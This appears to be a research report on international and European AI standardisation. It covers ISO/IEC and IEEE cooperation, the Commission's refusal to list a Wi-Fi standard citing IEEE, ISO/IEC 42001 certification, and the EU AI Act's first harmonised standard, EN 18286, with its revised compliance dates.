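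ISO and IEC texts can become European standards under two established agreements. The Vienna Agreement links ISO with CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement links IEC with CENELEC. Both allow parallel votes, in which members of the two organisations vote on the same draft. If it passes in both, the organisations publish it as an international and a European standard. The European bodies can also adopt a text that ISO and IEC have already published, as they did with ISO/IEC 22989 and 23894.

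For a while it was unclear how the agreements applied to SC 42, presumably because it belongs to both ISO and IEC while each agreement covers only one of them. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022) lists this uncertainty among the past year's challenges and reports that the committee had "established applicability". According to CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, to support SC 42's work.

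An IEEE standard normally has to become an ISO or IEC standard before it can use this route. Soler Garrido and colleagues thought other arrangements were possible, such as the workshop agreements in which CEN, CENELEC, IEEE and others were working together on subjects such as digital sovereignty. These agreements are quicker to write than European standards, but they have a lower status and cannot serve as harmonised standards. Soler Garrido and colleagues also hoped the renewed liaison with SC 42 would lead to more cooperation.

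### The Wi-Fi standard that the Commission would not list

The best illustration of the rule is *Current status of ISO/IEC/IEEE PSDO agreement*, a 2025 draft letter from James Gilb to the president of IEEE SA. Gilb chairs IEEE 802, the networking committee.

Suppose a company wants to sell a 6 GHz Wi-Fi router in Europe. If the European Commission has listed a harmonised standard for such equipment in the EU's Official Journal, the company can test the router against it and declare for itself that the router complies. Without a listed standard, the company needs an independent assessor, known as a notified body, to approve the router, which costs more and delays the launch.

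ETSI wrote the harmonised standard for this equipment, EN 303 687. Its first version contained a normative reference to IEEE 802.11ax-2021, so a manufacturer had to follow part of the IEEE document to meet the European one. According to Gilb, the Commission does not list harmonised standards with normative references to documents from outside ISO, IEC, ITU and the three European organisations. It told ETSI that it would not list EN 303 687 or would list it only with restrictions. Manufacturers therefore had to go to notified bodies, and ETSI had to remove the reference from the standard.

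Gilb writes that the Commission would have accepted the reference to the IEEE document if ISO had published the same text, so the engineering was not the problem. Instead, other organisations have to write requirements "similar to or identical to" IEEE's so that European standards can use them. Gilb thinks this lowers the value of the IEEE standard.

The letter gives one side's account and states that it represents only the views of IEEE 802. The draft lists its approval as "TBD", so it is unclear whether the committee ever approved or sent it. The letter also doesn't explain why the PSDO process had broken down for some networking standards, calling this "a complex issue". Patents are probably the reason, since JD Supra reports negative letters for most amendments to the Wi-Fi standard and 802.11ax is one of those amendments, but Gilb does not make this connection.

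The same rule would apply to European AI standards. JTC 21 could cite ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 in a harmonised standard for the AI Act. The JRC had found the draft of IEEE 7003, on bias, useful, but JTC 21 could cite that standard in the same way only if ISO or IEC adopted it first. Otherwise, JTC 21 would have to write its own version, as ETSI did, or get permission to copy IEEE's text.

### What counts as an international standard

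IEEE does not accept that only three organisations can write international standards. IEEE (2025) announced that a new international exchange of AI standards would include more than 100 IEEE standards. In the announcement, IEEE SA's managing director describes the association as "adhering to the WTO principles". A WTO committee agreed these principles in 2000. They call for transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries, but they do not name any approved bodies. IEEE's adherence is self-declared, since the WTO does not certify standards bodies.

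The US government, much like IEEE, considers a standard international if the process behind it meets the principles, whoever runs that process. This suits the United States, where private organisations such as IEEE produce many widely used standards. The EU prefers a fixed list of organisations, which suits Europe because its many countries each have a vote in ISO and IEC.

Both sides have better arguments than national advantage. Membership through national bodies gives every country, including those with few engineers at large technology companies, a recognised place in the process. And because a listed harmonised standard has legal effects, the Commission has good reason to care who controls the documents it cites. But EN 303 687 cited a dated edition, 802.11ax-2021, which IEEE could not have altered without issuing a new one. Under the fixed list, how a text was developed also makes no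 difference. IEEE 7000 counted as an international standard in EU law only after the vote in SC 7, although its words and authors had not changed.

Under the principle of coherence, international bodies should avoid duplicating each other's work. Both organisations have published documents on algorithmic bias, so neither has a strong case that it meets this principle.

In his letter, Gilb asks IEEE SA either to get all of the networking committee's standards through ISO and IEC or to find another way for governments to recognise them as international. Following the WTO principles had evidently not been enough to gain that recognition in Europe. The EU amended Regulation 1025/2012 in 2022, giving national standards bodies more control over how the European organisations respond to the Commission's requests, but it did not change the list of international bodies. In May 2025 the Commission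 announced that it planned to revise the regulation again. IEEE's position would improve only if the revision changed the definition of an international standard or allowed harmonised standards to cite other organisations' work.

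## Certification and use by regulators, December 2023 to December 2026

In December 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard that SC 42 had been considering since 2019. Auditors can certify a company against it, but not against SC 42's vocabulary or its guidance on risk. Colorado named 42001 in a 2024 law. But the European Commission decided that 42001 did not match the EU AI Act, so JTC 21, the European committee on AI, wrote a separate standard, EN 18286.

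### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. A company that already holds one of those certificates can extend its existing system to AI. The main requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which form a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. The firm from the earlier example, which sells a CV scorer to a supermarket chain, might meet them like this:

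| Clause | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| 4. Context of the organisation | Decides which AI systems and parts of the business to include, and lists who has an interest in them |
| 5. Leadership | Has its directors approve an AI policy and name the people responsible |
| 6. Planning | Assesses the scorer's risks and its effects on applicants, chooses controls and sets objectives |
| 7. Support | Provides money, trained staff and up-to-date documents |
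| 8. Operation | Carries out the plans, and repeats the assessments when the scorer changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measures results, audits itself and reports to the directors |
| 10. Improvement | Finds the causes of failures and corrects them |

Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives, which cover subjects such as AI policies, data and relations with suppliers. One control covers recording where data came from, and another covers giving outsiders a way to report harm. A firm compares its controls with the list and must justify leaving any out, so two certified firms can have different controls.

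The standard requires a risk assessment and, for systems that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society, an impact assessment. If the firm followed only the risk guidance in ISO/IEC 23894, it could overlook parents returning to work. The impact assessment makes that harder. In May 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42005, which gives separate guidance on impact assessments. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, organisations using it should consider a system's foreseeable uses and document its possible effects throughout its life.

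Neither document defines how much harm is acceptable. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) points out that 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable or high risk to context, contracts or the law. The firm could have an excellent procedure for reviewing biased scores and still tolerate more bias than an applicant would.

### Certificates for organisations, products and people

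Certification bodies issue certificates, not ISO or IEC. A company hires a certification body to audit its management system, and an accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. According to Dhiman, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

Certifiers of all management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for those that audit AI management systems. It is meant to ensure that auditors know enough about matters such as data quality and ethics to judge whether a company manages them well. Certifiers had no international standard specific to these audits for the first 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, so a certificate from that period may reflect a less specialised audit.

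IEEE's CertifAIEd programme certifies products and professionals. IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* lists four criteria: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. For the CV scorer, an assessor would examine the product itself, including whether it treats groups of applicants unfairly. IEEE also trains assessors to examine their clients' systems.

A supermarket chain choosing a scorer would probably learn more from a product assessment, because a 42001 certificate can cover a company without showing that any particular model works well. But a product assessment can go out of date when the company retrains the model, whereas annual 42001 audits should check how the company handles such changes. IEEE both writes the CertifAIEd criteria and runs the programme, while the 42001 system separates the standards writers from the certifiers and the accreditation bodies.

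Neither IEEE's 2025 announcement about its AI standards nor SC 42's business plan for that year gives the number of certificates issued, so it is hard to say which programme companies use more.

### How governments use the standards

Dhiman reports that Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, recognised 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence. A company accused of a violation could use its compliance with the standard as part of its defence. The law gave the same recognition to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026, so companies can no longer rely on the 2024 provision.

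In the United States, NIST's framework may be a stronger competitor to 42001 than anything from IEEE. The framework is voluntary and offers no certificate, but Dhiman writes that federal agencies and public buyers increasingly treat it as an expected baseline. NIST has published crosswalks, tables that show how its framework corresponds to international standards. SC 42's 2025 plan lists a similar crosswalk between 42001 and AI Verify, Singapore's government-backed framework for testing AI. Crosswalks let a company reuse its records, but they do not make 42001 compulsory.

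Europe has adopted 42001 as a standard without giving it a special legal effect. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) refers to it as BS EN ISO/IEC 42001, and the "EN" marks it as a European standard as well as a British one. A German version is available, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, an article on a data protection consultancy's blog.

IEEE's standards have official uses too. BSI adopted the joint ISO/IEC/IEEE edition of IEEE 7000, and the JRC recommended parts of the series to European standardisers. The US Department of Defense uses ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, which counts as official use of both bodies' work. IEEE also mentions training for governments and non-governmental organisations, and recognition in a 2024 report by the UN's advisory body on AI. It credits *Ethically Aligned Design* with informing the OECD's AI principles and parts of the UN's Global Digital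 Compact.

If IEEE is right about the OECD principles, its early work may have influenced many governments that never cite an IEEE standard. But such influence is hard to measure, and the claim comes from IEEE itself. A company also cannot show an auditor that it complies with *Ethically Aligned Design*, as it can with ISO/IEC 42001.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough for the AI Act

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards states a preference for international standards, which made ISO/IEC 42001 an obvious candidate. But the Commission concluded that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 "are not aligned" with the system the Act requires, and requested a new standard.

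Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company manages AI according to its own objectives and criteria for acceptable risk, whereas the EU AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights from products that companies put on the market. In CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18286*, quality can mean meeting every duty that the Act places on providers.

If the firm finds that its scorer still marks down parents after retraining, 42001 requires it to assess the problem, decide what to do and record the decision. Management might accept the remaining bias because a further fix would make the scorer less accurate, and the firm could keep its certificate if it had followed its procedures. The Act sets requirements for the data, risk management and human oversight of high-risk systems such as this one. If the scorer fails to meet one of these, management's acceptance of the risk does not make the scorer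 legal.

The firm also chooses which activities its 42001 system covers, whereas its duties under the Act depend on the product's intended purpose and the firm's role as its provider. IEEE 7000 and CertifAIEd are closer to the Act in this respect because both deal with particular products. But IEEE 7000 leaves the choice of values to the firm.

ISO/IEC 42001 partly overlaps with the Act's requirements. It requires companies to consider effects on people and, like EN 18286, is a standard for managing an organisation. BSI advises companies that already use 42001 to work from a mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing system. A certified firm would probably have much of the paperwork it needs, such as records of responsibilities, training and internal audits, but it would still have to check each of the Act's requirements separately.

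### The European standards and the new dates

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers ten areas, including quality management. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes seven main drafts as they stood in January 2026. One is EN 18286, and the other six cover risk management; datasets; bias; cybersecurity; accuracy and robustness; and logging, transparency and human oversight. JTC 21 was therefore writing its own standards on risk and bias, although SC 42 had already published documents on both.

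JTC 21 still used ISO/IEC work for more technical subjects. The supporting standards that Nannini and colleagues list include ISO/IEC texts on logging, evaluating language systems and measuring performance. The ISO/IEC text was chosen for logging even though the JRC had given the draft of IEEE 7001 its highest score for record-keeping. SC 42 and JTC 21 also planned a joint vote on specifications for functional safety. But SC 42's 2025 plan again lists the agreements between the international and European bodies as a challenge, three years after the committee reported that it had settled how they applied.

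EN 18286 was ready first. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, although the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication at the end of July.

At that point the standard had no special legal effect, because the Commission first had to check it against the Act and cite it in the EU's Official Journal. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es about the first harmonised standard for the Act.

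A provider that follows EN 18286 now has a presumption of conformity for the requirements the standard covers, so an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not have this effect. EN 18286 also does not create a presumption that the CV scorer's data are good enough or that recruiters can properly oversee the scorer. Other standards in the programme cover those subjects.

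The EU originally planned to apply the rules for high-risk systems before any of these standards were available. The rules for listed uses, such as recruitment, were due on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law were due a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and other support, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

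The EU then amended the Act and set new dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. Dhiman gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the original timetable, the CV scorer's provider would have had to comply about ten weeks before the Commission cited EN 18286. The provider now has more than thirteen months after the citation to comply.

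CEN and CENELEC hoped to finish the remaining standards by the end of 2026. To save time, they decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies vote and outsiders can comment. Nannini and colleagues note that people outside the committees had little chance to influence the drafts before that stage because confidentiality rules applied.

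On 27 November 2026, after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates business lobbying, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in this process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A shorter procedure gives companies more time to prepare, but these standards help determine what complies with a law on fundamental rights, so there is a good case for letting more people see how committees write them.

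### The size of SC 42 and China's investment

By September 2025 SC 42 had 49 participating and 26 observing national bodies, compared with 22 and 11 in January 2019. It had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more, including 17 new projects. More than 800 experts took part, and developing countries made up about a third of the members. The newer projects cover subjects such as reports of AI incidents, risks from generative AI and testing AI systems.

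The growth in membership matters for adoption because each national body can publish SC 42's texts as its own standards. In Luxembourg, a single national commission gives its members access to both SC 42 and JTC 21, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the country's standards agency, ILNAS. Experts there can work on an international text and its European counterpart through the same organisation.

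China offers the clearest evidence of state investment in AI standards. In November 2026 its market regulator said the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. The regulator coordinated 15 technical standards bodies to develop the sector standards.

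The figure does not show that China controls SC 42. Xinhua does not name the organisations that issued the standards or define what it means to lead one. SC 42 had only 101 published and active projects in 2025, so a large share of the 78 almost certainly came from other committees or organisations. The only SC 42 working group listed as headed by China in 2025 was the one on computational approaches. Ireland led the groups on foundational standards and trustworthiness, and the committee's chair and manager came from the United States.

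### IEEE's position since 2025

The International AI Standards Exchange is a central repository meant to help regulators, developers and others find standards. It grew out of the UN advisory body's 2024 report, and IEEE was a partner in setting it up. In July 2025, the Exchange added IEEE's portfolio of more than 100 AI-related standards.

The sizes of the IEEE and SC 42 portfolios are not directly comparable. IEEE's total is more than twice SC 42's 40 publications, but it includes older technical standards, and the 7000 series is only a small part of it. SC 42's total covers one committee and excludes AI standards from elsewhere in ISO and IEC.

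IEEE presents its openness as an advantage and describes CertifAIEd as compatible with laws such as the AI Act. Compatibility may help a company prepare for an inspection, but it is IEEE's own description and does not create a presumption of conformity. The Exchange could bring IEEE's work to governments that would otherwise look only at ISO and IEC. But being listed in its repository does not oblige a government to use a standard, and does not remove the EU's restriction on citing IEEE texts.
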